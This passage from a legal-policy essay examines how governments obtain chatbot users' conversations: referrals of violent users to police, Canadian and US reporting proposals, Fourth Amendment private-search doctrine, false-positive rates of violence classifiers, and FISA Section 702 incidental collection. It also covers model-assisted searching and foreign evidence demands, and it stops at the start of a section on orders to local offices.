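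These reports far outnumber referrals for violence, partly because a known image can be matched by its hash and possessing it is usually a crime in itself, whereas a violent message may be evidence of a plan or may just be a joke or part of a novel. OpenAI made about 75,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the same period a year earlier.

The statute applies to "providers", defined as electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two categories as in the SCA. OpenAI says the law requires it and other frontier model companies to report child abuse. That position is hard to separate from its claim that the SCA covers ChatGPT. If a higher court rejected that claim, the ruling would also cast doubt on the duty to report, and Congress would have good reason to amend the definition quickly.

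### Proposed duties to report violence

Four months after the shooting, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not require the risk to be imminent, so its threshold looks lower than OpenAI's.

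These would be guidelines, and the bill as introduced does not directly require anyone to notify the police of planned violence. But section 52 would let the government make binding regulations on what a chatbot's operator must do when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. A later government could perhaps use that power to make referrals compulsory without returning to Parliament.

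The bill is also ambiguous about monitoring. Section 12 says that nothing in the bill requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. Yet section 51 would require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses an intention to commit a potentially lethal act. To do that, an operator would need software that checks what every user types. The operator would also have to keep records showing that it complied, which could add to its safety logs.

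The transparency rules are better designed. Each chatbot operator would tell the commission its criteria for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything else about notifications that might prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still learn far more than they do from OpenAI's single figure.

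As of early December 2026, the Safe Social Media Act was not law. The House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings on the bill from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Geist appeared before the committee on 1 December and criticised how much the bill leaves to future regulations (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). Changes are likely, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

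Before the shooting, US states had begun to regulate how chatbots respond to users in crisis, without requiring operators to report them to the police. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a system that detects suicidal statements and directs users to crisis services. California's similar law took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how many such referrals they made.

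State courts could create a broader duty through negligence law. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Later California law tied the duty to a threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case would have to persuade a court to extend the rule from a therapist to a software company and from a named victim to a whole school. The company also lacks a therapist's training and has never met the user. But it may have far more of his words in writing, and it chose to have staff assess whether he was dangerous.

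### When a company's search becomes the government's

A provider can scan its users' chats without a warrant because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agents only repeated the employees' search. The agents would have needed separate justification to search further.

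This private-search rule covers the ordinary referral. If a reviewer at the company has read a conversation and sends it to the police, an officer can read the same conversation without a warrant. The referral doesn't allow the officer to browse the rest of the account, which would normally require a warrant.

The rule is harder to apply when only software has examined the material. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter flagged one image attached to an email as a match for a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email and its four attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened them all. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that NCMEC counts as a government body or at least the government's agent. He also found that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, since nobody at AOL had opened the email and the other three attachments could have contained anything.

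In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched all four images, but no employee had looked at the files before an officer opened them. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the officer needed a warrant because he learned much more from seeing the pictures than from the match. The appeals court for New York agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

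Other courts disagree. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), the federal appeals courts covering Texas and Ohio held that police may open a matched file without a warrant. They reasoned that hash matching is so reliable that the officer only confirms what the company already knows. A California state court also upheld the same search that was at issue in *Wilson*, when the same man appealed a separate state conviction.

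The disagreement matters less for conversations than it seems to. *Reddick* and *Miller* rely on the near certainty that a matched file is identical to one that someone has already identified as abuse. A classifier's violence score is far less certain, because it is a prediction about text that no one has read. An officer who opens a chat based only on a score would probably need a warrant under either view, unless the danger was urgent enough to excuse one.

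Machine-written summaries create a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer reads a summary of 300 conversations, opens five of them, and refers the user to the police. The police can read those five, but if the provider also attaches the other 295, an officer who opens them will see text that no employee had seen. Providers should therefore have a person read everything they intend to send, which would also reduce mistakes, and keep the access log as proof.

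### What follows if the law requires scanning

If a private company acts as the government's agent, its searches must meet the Fourth Amendment. Providers have mostly avoided being treated as agents because they scan for their own reasons, such as keeping abusive users off their services. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court for California accepted that explanation from Yahoo and Facebook. Section 2258A also supports the providers' position, because it requires them to report what they know about but expressly does not require them to monitor users or search for anything. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states held that a reporting duty alone did not make AOL a government agent.

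If a statute ordered AI companies to scan conversations for planned violence and report the results, the government could no longer defend the scans as private searches. The closest precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and the Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches even though private companies carried them out. The Court also treated tests that the rules only permitted as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made plain that it wanted the tests done and the results shared. A statute that only permitted AI companies to scan and report might therefore raise the same problem.

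Each scan would then be a government search of someone whom nobody suspected. The government would probably rely on the "special needs" exception, under which the Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), however, the Court refused to apply the exception to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital hoped to push the women into treatment, but its immediate method was to gather evidence for law enforcement. Scanning chats to report people to the police looks more like the hospital's programme than the railway tests. The government could answer that it cared more about preventing killings than about winning convictions, and some judges might accept this if the law tightly limited how prosecutors could use the results.

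If the government lost, a defendant could ask the court to exclude the reported conversation and any evidence the police found because of it, such as a gun in his bedroom. The first few defendants would probably fail, because under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) the good-faith exception extends to officers who reasonably relied on a statute that a court later strikes down. Prosecutors could no longer count on that exception for evidence gathered after the ruling. A law meant to catch more attackers could therefore make some of them harder to convict. It could still save lives, since the police could act on a warning even if a court later excluded the evidence.

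The law is less clear when officials apply political pressure without a statute. If American officials threatened a company as the Canadian ministers threatened OpenAI, a defendant could argue that the government was responsible for the company's later referrals. The company would be in a better position if it could show that it had set its reporting threshold for its own reasons and had refused some of the officials' requests.

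Lawmakers can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring companies to report only dangers they have already found. But a company could then reduce what it has to report by looking less. If it worried about liability, it might stop reviewing conversations, or build a system that prevents its staff from reading them.

### How many innocent people a good system flags

Almost any system for finding chatbot users who are planning serious violence will mostly flag people who are not. Suppose a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence this year. Its classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else (1 person in 10,000). Human reviewers then pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

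| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Referred after human review | 81 | About 1,000 |

Only about 1 in 1,100 users flagged by the classifier is planning violence, so automatic referral to the police would be indefensible, even with a classifier this accurate. Human review raises the proportion to about 1 in 13, which means the police would still visit roughly 12 people who were not planning violence for each person who was. Of the 100 people planning violence, 19 would go unreported because the classifier missed 10 and reviewers dismissed the flags on 9.

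After a missed attack, spending money on better reviewers, with more time for each case, would do more good than the natural reaction of lowering the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold lets the classifier catch 95 of the 100 dangerous people but makes it flag 1 in 1,000 of the others. If reviewers stay as accurate as before, referrals of dangerous people rise from 81 to about 86, while referrals of everyone else rise from 1,000 to 10,000. That is about 2,000 more wrong referrals for each additional dangerous person referred. Review would probably also get worse, because the same staff would have a million flags to read instead of 100,000.

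The results depend heavily on the number of people planning violence, which nobody knows. If it were 10,000 instead of 100, the original system would refer 8,100 of them along with the same 1,000 others, and almost nine in ten referrals would be right. Threats against a former partner are much more common than planned school shootings, so a provider may be fairly accurate about threats to partners and very inaccurate about school shootings. Regulators should therefore ask for outcomes by type of threat. OpenAI's total of 200 referrals in a quarter doesn't show whether most of them were right.

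### Weighing a wrong referral against a missed one

Supporters of more referrals argue that a police visit to an innocent user is unpleasant but usually brief, while a missed attacker may kill several people. On the original assumptions, if the police stopped even a quarter of the 81 real planners, they would prevent about 20 attacks while making 1,000 unnecessary visits, a tradeoff many people would accept. The police can also find out things that a company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, adds that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. Without a rule, whichever reviewer handles the case decides whether to report the user.

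This argument's weak point is its assumption that visits are brief. In the Brazilian case, police arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would attack officers and kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody, and on his release a court barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has cited the case as an example of referrals making a positive difference. There isn't enough public information to tell whether the referral saved the child's life or led police to jail a man for his fantasies. The problem the lawyer raises is easy to fix. A provider should always send both sides of a conversation, because the replies can show whether the user was writing a story or whether the chatbot introduced the violent idea.

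Wrong referrals also affect people whom the police never visit. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting his family may never act on them and may be trying to get help. If he expects a chatbot to report him, he may not tell anyone. A careful attacker can switch to an open-weight model and run it on his own computer without monitoring. More aggressive reporting could drive away some of the people a provider most wants to reach, and it would be hard to measure how many.

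The Canadian law professor Michael Geist fears that legal duties would make companies report too much. Geist (2026) recalls that critics of a 2021 Canadian proposal for monitoring and rapid reporting warned of this, and of more surveillance of lawful speech. Companies do have an incentive to over-report, because missing a killer exposes them to lawsuits and criticism from ministers, while a person they wrongly report may never learn who contacted the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy would rather regulate how companies design their chatbots than simply make them report private conversations. That priority is sensible given what ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar, but it doesn't settle what a reviewer should do once a dangerous conversation has happened.

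Some measures fall between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on violence. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for violating its rules on violence. After Altman and Solomon spoke, reports described a plan for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police. The experts would know local services and might catch mistakes, but more people would see private chats, and users would need to know whether the experts worked for the government.

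The case for a referral is strong when a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation and found signs that the user means to act, such as acquiring a weapon or studying a real location. The lack of a date should not rule out a referral. The case is weak when the only evidence is an automated score or a dark theme that could be fiction. For cases in between, a second reviewer and a specialist can look at the conversation within hours, and the company can keep watching the account instead of banning it immediately. A ban on its own may be the worst response to a dangerous user, because he can open another account and the company may not recognise him. When a company does refer someone, it should tell the police how confident it is that the threat is real and what evidence suggests otherwise, so that officers can decide whether to knock or force entry.

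## Tracing how conversations are collected when someone else is the target

The government can read what a person wrote without demanding that person's records or receiving a referral about them, because a person's words often appear in other people's accounts. This is called incidental collection, the lawful gathering of one person's communications while someone else is the target. Courts developed the domestic rules for it in cases about phone taps and seized computers.

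### Overheard calls and copied hard drives

In *United States v. Kahn* (1974), FBI agents had a court order to tap the home phones of Irving Kahn, a suspected bookmaker, and record calls by him and "others as yet unknown". They heard his wife, Minnie, discuss bets with him and with a known gambler. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the calls against her too. The wiretap statute required the application to name only people investigators already had probable cause to suspect, and they had not suspected her.

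A wiretap on one person also picks up everyone who talks to him. The statute limits the harm by requiring agents to minimize what they collect, which in practice means they stop listening when a call has nothing to do with the crime. This works badly for a stored chat account, because the provider hands over the record all at once and someone has to read it to learn which parts are irrelevant.

Under the plain view doctrine, police carrying out a lawful search can seize evidence of a different crime if its incriminating nature is immediately obvious. In a house, this has limits. Officers looking for a stolen television can't open a jewellery box, and in *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) the Supreme Court held that an officer needed probable cause even to move a stereo and read its serial number. In a chat account, an officer has to look at each conversation to decide whether the warrant covers it,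 so almost everything can come into plain view.

The federal appeals court for California resisted that result in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010). Agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for the test results of ten players, but took a computer directory with results for hundreds of players and many other people. They claimed the rest was in plain view. The court upheld orders to return the data. In a separate opinion that does not bind other judges, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski advised them to make the government give up the plain-view argument in such cases, have separate staff sort the data, and return or destroy whatever the warrant did not cover.

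In *United States v. Ganias*, the government kept files unrelated to its original search and later searched them for evidence against their owner. In 2003, Army investigators copied the hard drives of an accountant, Stavros Ganias, to look for evidence about two of his clients, and kept complete copies. By 2006, investigators suspected Ganias himself of tax evasion and got a second warrant to search the copies. A panel of the federal appeals court for New York held in 2014 that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping his unrelated files for so long. In 2016, the full court allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the second warrant. It did not decide whether keeping the files was constitutional.

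### Other people's words in a suspect's account

Suppose the warrant for Martin Hale's chats had covered his whole account. His sister once emailed him about income she was hiding from the tax authorities, and he pasted the email into the chatbot to ask whether she could go to prison. A detective reading the account for evidence of arson would see the email, and could probably use it under the plain view doctrine.

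The sister would have little chance of keeping the email out of her own trial. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that people can object only to searches that violate their own Fourth Amendment rights, and she had given her brother the email to use as he liked. Hale could object to the search, but he might have no reason to if police had dropped the arson case.

Her protection therefore depends on limits that a judge sets before the search. Kozinski's suggestions would suit chat accounts, especially the use of separate staff to sort the data. Providers could help by marking which text the user typed and which text an AI agent fetched from an inbox or shared folder. A judge could then exclude the fetched text from the warrant unless police explained why they needed it. If police keep a full copy and later become interested in the sister, they should get a new warrant, as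 the investigators in *Ganias* did, although the law is unsettled on whether they must.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows large-scale incidental collection by design. Congress enacted it in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could obtain foreigners' communications from US companies without a separate court order for each person. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, but collection continues under earlier approvals.

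The process begins with a certification, in which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which meets in secret, to approve the categories of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting it. They do this each year. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists four categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court sometimes refuses. It rejected the first drug trafficking application because the rules on Americans' information were not strict enough, then approved an amended version two months later.

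Analysts then choose targets without the court approving each one. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) is interested in an arms broker in Istanbul who uses a US chatbot. An analyst selects an email address or other identifier the broker uses and writes down the reasons for believing that the broker is abroad, is not a "US person", and is likely to have foreign intelligence. US persons include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live. The Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision afterwards.

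The government then issues a directive requiring the provider to help. The provider can challenge the directive before the FISC, which can order the provider to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

The agencies store what they collect in their own databases. The NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) can all hold raw data, meaning data they have not yet applied the privacy rules to. The FBI gets the smallest share. In 2025 it received data on about 3% of targets, because it is allowed to receive only material relevant to one of its full national security investigations.

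Analysts can query the stored data for an American's name or email address. This does not collect anything new, but it can bring together everything that different foreign targets' communications contain about that person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), FBI staff normally need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for such a search and must record their reasons. Since 2024, they have also needed the deputy director's approval to search for politicians or journalists, and have been barred from searching solely for evidence of a crime except in a few situations, such as a threat to life.

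Minimization rules govern what happens to information about Americans. Agencies normally replace an American's name in a report with a label such as "USP1", and another agency that wants the name must ask for it. Agencies are also supposed to delete most unreviewed data after five years. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that officials can keep material longer if they decide it serves an authorized intelligence purpose.

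### Whether an AI company can receive a directive

An AI company can probably receive a Section 702 directive, and the 2024 amendments made this more likely. Directives go to an "electronic communication service provider". That term covers phone companies, the two types of service in the Stored Communications Act (SCA), and any other communication service provider with access to communications as customers send or store them.

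Before 2024, an AI company had a reasonable argument that its chatbot did not qualify. In 2023, the court that hears appeals from the FISC upheld a ruling in favour of a company that had refused a directive. The published opinions are heavily redacted, but the judges asked whether the particular service met the definition, rather than treating the company as a provider for every purpose. Under that approach, Google would not have to accept a directive for Gemini just because it also runs Gmail.

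Congress responded in 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted homes, hotels and other public accommodation, community facilities and restaurants. AI companies have access to servers that store prompts. Even if a court decided that a prompt is not a communication because no person receives it, those servers may also hold emails that the company's AI agents have read for users. The Justice Department promised that year to apply the new wording only to the type of company involved in the earlier case, but that promise would be easier to withdraw than a limit in the statute.

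If higher courts followed Judge Corley and did not apply the SCA to ChatGPT, users would lose that statute's limits on disclosure, but OpenAI could still fall under Section 702 because the wider definition covers companies through their equipment.

Existing directives remain valid despite the lapse, but an AI company that first received one after 12 June could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it. The government would answer that the court's approval is still in force and includes the power to carry it out. The transition rules support the government's reading fairly well, though no published decision settles the point.

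No public evidence shows whether any AI company has received a Section 702 directive. A recipient could not say so, and the range OpenAI publishes for national security demands includes zero. It is also unclear whether a directive would cover flags, classifier scores and machine-written summaries as well as the conversations. A summary of the Istanbul broker's chats would be useful to the NSA, and the government might argue that the provider must supply it as part of the assistance a directive requires.

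### When the other party is a machine

Descriptions of Section 702 usually involve an American who emails or phones a foreign target. The NSA collects the target's communications, so it gets the American's side too. A chatbot conversation has only one human participant, so if the NSA collects the Istanbul broker's chats, it gets his prompts and the chatbot's replies, and there is no American correspondent.

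An American's own chats are also fairly safe from this type of collection. The government can't target her, and her messages go to a chatbot, not to the broker. It can't collect her chats merely because they mention him, either. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a target without being to or from one, a practice called "abouts" collection, but Congress banned it under Section 702 in 2024.

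Americans' words can still reach the database when a target pastes them into a chat. The broker might ask the chatbot to translate an email from a supplier in Ohio or summarise a long group discussion. Foreign users of US chatbots may do this constantly, since translating and summarising are ordinary uses. The supplier might never have used a chatbot, and would have no way of knowing that the broker had pasted her email into one.

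Shared workspaces are closer to the usual case. If the broker and the Ohio supplier work in the same project, the record may contain messages from both. A directive aimed at the broker's account might require the provider to hand over the shared thread, including parts he never opened. Providers could limit this by storing who wrote each message and who had access to it, which would at least let them separate the target's own messages.

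AI agents could lead to much more being collected, since they can copy messages from the broker's inbox into the chat record. Even if his email provider is a foreign company that a directive can't reach, the NSA might get the copied messages from the US company that runs the agent.

The agencies can also target the wrong person. An American student in Berlin may look foreign, and so may someone in Texas who routes her connection through Germany for privacy. Midpage's *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* distinguishes this "inadvertent" targeting from incidental collection. Inadvertent targeting is more serious for chatbot users, because the agency would get the American's own conversations, perhaps years of them. The agencies have to report such mistakes to the FISC and may have to delete the data.

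Safety monitoring could indirectly help the agencies choose targets. Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, so the government could not use it to demand every foreign account flagged for weapons. But if a company reported a group of foreign hackers and included their email addresses, the NSA could target those addresses.

The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' communications it collects under Section 702, so outsiders can't say how much chatbots add to the total. For now, pasted text and agents seem the most important routes, because both are part of normal chatbot use.

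### How often agencies search for Americans

The government publishes counts of its searches for Americans, and ODNI gives these figures for the past three years. The FBI's years run from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms used by the FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| US-person search terms at the NSA, CIA and NCTC | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

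The FBI's total was 119,383 in 2022, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, so it fell by 94% in three years. The figures count distinct search terms, so an American with a total of ten email addresses and phone numbers could account for ten, while 50 searches for one address would add only one. The FBI also runs some searches in batches, and counts every term in a batch as American if any of them is.

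Part of the fall followed scandals over improper FBI searches. The FISC called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, lists improper searches for information about protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress then wrote the FBI's approval and record-keeping rules into law.

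But the recent totals are incomplete. The FBI's "Advanced Filter Function" let staff choose a case file or a target's account from a menu and see communications with particular people. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the Justice Department found the tool was running new queries of raw data, when it was supposed to sort earlier results. The FBI had not kept enough records to check whether those queries followed the rules, and later switched the tool off.

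The problem may have continued. The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the judge who renewed the programme in March 2026 objected to tools analysts use to process messages. According to the Brennan Center, press reports describe a second FBI filter and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. The judge's opinion is still secret. In September, Baratta wrote in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) that the legal deadline for declassifying it had passed almost two weeks earlier. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

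Some of the decline is probably real, since the new rules make a casual search more trouble. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, acknowledged in testimony to Congress that the FBI's rate of violations seemed to have fallen. She also pointed out that auditors could not check unrecorded searches.

### Whether a search for an American needs a warrant

The leading case on these searches comes from the same appeals court as *Ganias* and also concerns what the government may do with data it already holds. In 2011, the FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, as he tried to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years. While he was in prison, the government revealed that it had collected some of its evidence under Section 702.

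In 2019, the appeals court held that the government does not need a warrant to collect a foreign target's emails with an American. It treated a later search of the stored emails for information about that American as a separate step that must also be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The judges worried that a vast database open to domestic police would make such searches look "more like a general warrant". They also cited *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had lawfully arrested. The judges did not know enough about the searches in Hasbajrami's case to rule on them, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

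Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled on that question in an opinion released in January 2025. She held that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains. She rejected the government's argument for a foreign intelligence exception because the searches took place over many months and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. She still allowed the evidence, since agents in 2011 had followed court-approved rules and could not have known that they needed a warrant.

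Hall was the first judge to require a warrant for these searches. The FISC held in 2024 that the searches do not need one, and Croner (2025), in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, calls Hall's decision flawed. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says the appeals court heard arguments on 28 April in a second appeal. The court had issued no public ruling by early December. If it upholds Hall's view, agencies might continue to search without warrants under the FISC's rules, but risk losing the evidence in prosecutions in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

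The government's best argument is that it often runs searches at the start of an investigation, before it has probable cause. An agent who learns that an American's phone number appeared in a terrorist's contacts may want to know quickly whether the two have spoken. A search can also clear someone. In ODNI's example, a woman shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist, and a search shows that she is a different person. Some searches protect Americans, including companies that foreign hackers plan to attack. The government adds that it already holds the data lawfully and that a search collects nothing more.

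Officials also cite the programme's overall value. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' communications, but it has little bearing on whether searching Americans' messages should require a warrant, because most of that intelligence may come from reading what the targets wrote.

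Critics reply that the government would have needed a warrant to collect an American's messages if it had targeted her, so it should need one to search for them afterwards. They also argue that internal approval has failed repeatedly. The government's own figures weaken its argument about early investigations. More than half of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 concerned people who were already subjects or targets of an FBI investigation. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, whom the FBI could often ask for consent.

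A warrant for every search would still be a heavy burden. The FISC's individual surveillance orders covered only about 600 targets in 2025, compared with thousands of search terms. The Brennan Center's proposal is more practical, because agents would need a warrant or similar order only before they read an American's communications. They could still run a search without court approval to see whether it returned anything, and many searches return nothing. With exceptions for emergencies and consent, this rule would preserve most of the speed the government wants.

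The rule would matter even more if agencies held chatbot conversations. An American who emails a foreign target chooses to send him that email, but chatbot conversations can include material she never chose to send him, such as a private document that an AI agent found in a shared folder or a message that a friend pasted in.

### What the June 2026 lapse changed

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after a dispute over reforms and over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to lead the intelligence office temporarily. Little has changed in practice so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives continue until they expire. The FISC can still enforce directives, and companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits. The FISC accepted similar reasoning in 2008, when a company resisted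 a directive under an earlier law that had expired.

The current one-year approval dates from 17 March 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to persuade the FISC that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Istanbul broker might not qualify as either if he worked only for himself.

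Renewal is uncertain. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want it this year, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes it without major reforms. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) says supporters hope to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups object to this without a proper debate and vote. As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include it.

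The competing bills would affect AI companies very differently. One, H.R. 8035, would extend the law unchanged, including the 2024 definition of a provider. Another, S. 3893, would narrow that definition and require a warrant for searches about Americans. Congress should at least say whether chatbots are covered, so that companies do not have to argue the point in a secret court.

### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

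If Section 702 ends, agencies may rely more on Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs intelligence collection outside FISA, mostly abroad. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

Collection under the order does not need a court's approval and does not have to start with a target. According to Just Security, a programme called SOMALGET recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The order almost certainly covers far more data than Section 702, and nobody outside the government knows how many Americans' communications are included. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans.

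The order does not let agencies compel a US company to hand over chats, so they have to collect data in other ways, such as copying internet traffic abroad. This works less well for chatbots than it did for phone calls because providers encrypt messages between the user's device and their servers. An agency that copied the traffic would usually see who connected to the service and when, but not the text.

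Americans who use a chatbot run by a foreign company are probably more exposed. An agency could try to get into the company's servers abroad without court approval, and if it succeeded, it would find Americans' conversations alongside everyone else's. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but Americans' chats with a Chinese or Russian service would be an obvious source of information about the company and its users.

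### Searching by meaning

Language models make it harder to apply the rules to data the agencies already hold. Most of the protection for Americans begins when an analyst enters an American's name, phone number or email address. The system records the term, and someone can check whether the analyst had a good reason to use it.

Just Security points out that a language model can find an American without such a term. An analyst might ask, "Who is organising the protests at the port?" The model could identify a woman in Seattle from messages that never use the word "protest", and the log would contain no American's name. The analyst might not even have been looking for an American. The result would be much the same as that of a search for her, but there would be no approval, written reason or entry in the annual statistics.

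In the dispute over the FBI's filter tool, the Justice Department treated staff's use of the tool as querying raw data, even though they chose options from a menu. A court could reason that asking a model to read the database is also a query, however the analyst phrases it. It would be harder to decide when the query concerns an American, since that may not be clear until the results appear.

Masking has a similar weakness, because a report may call someone "USP1" but still mention her job, her town and a recent trip. A model that compares several reports might work out who she is without anyone asking for her name, and the official count of unmasked names would miss such cases. Chat records would make this easier because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 US identities at other agencies' request, almost twice as many as in 2024. The increase was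 mainly due to one report on foreign attempts to hack US infrastructure.

Models could also weaken the five-year limit on keeping data. An agency's staff have time to review only some of what it collects, so much of it expires unread. A model could review all of it and suggest a reason to keep almost any message. Officials would still have to approve longer retention, but they might approve thousands of plausible suggestions without reading them closely.

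These are predictions about how agencies could use the technology, and any FISC rulings on it are classified. Models also make mistakes, and an analyst who trusts a model too readily might open an investigation into someone who merely resembles a suspect. Just Security recommends that Congress require agencies to disclose how they use these models and show that the privacy rules still work. A sensible rule would apply to results as well as search terms. The system would record each question and every American whose messages the model used, and hide those messages until the analyst had the approval required for a search by name.

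## Handling demands from governments outside the United States

Foreign police investigating a ChatGPT user may need records from a company based in California. They can ask the US government to get them, order the company to produce them under an international agreement, or serve an order on the company's local office.

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which governments collect evidence for each other, usually under a treaty. A detective in Munich, for example, sends her request through the German authorities to the US Justice Department. Its lawyers ask an American judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause. The records go back the same way. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that this can take months. The user may delete the chat in the meantime, so the detective should ask for preservation first.

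A German warrant isn't enough for a US company to hand over the content of a conversation, because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) has no general exception for foreign orders. The SCA restricts voluntary disclosure of account data only when the recipient is an American government body, so the company may choose to give a foreign police force a user's name and IP address. *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes how this voluntary cooperation grew into an informal channel alongside mutual legal assistance treaties.

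Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. If higher courts agreed with her, the main American law that stops a chatbot company from handing conversations to a foreign government would no longer apply.

### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The 2018 CLOUD Act lets the US government sign agreements that lift the SCA's bar for particular countries. The agreement with the UK took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. British authorities can now send an order directly to a US company without involving an American judge.

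The order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person, account or other identifier. It can't target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the foreign government can't use it to infringe freedom of speech. Requiring a specific identifier should rule out most reverse prompt searches, although a prosecutor might argue that a long and distinctive prompt is an identifier.

The EU has no such agreement yet. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes one as still under negotiation in June.

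### Orders to a local office

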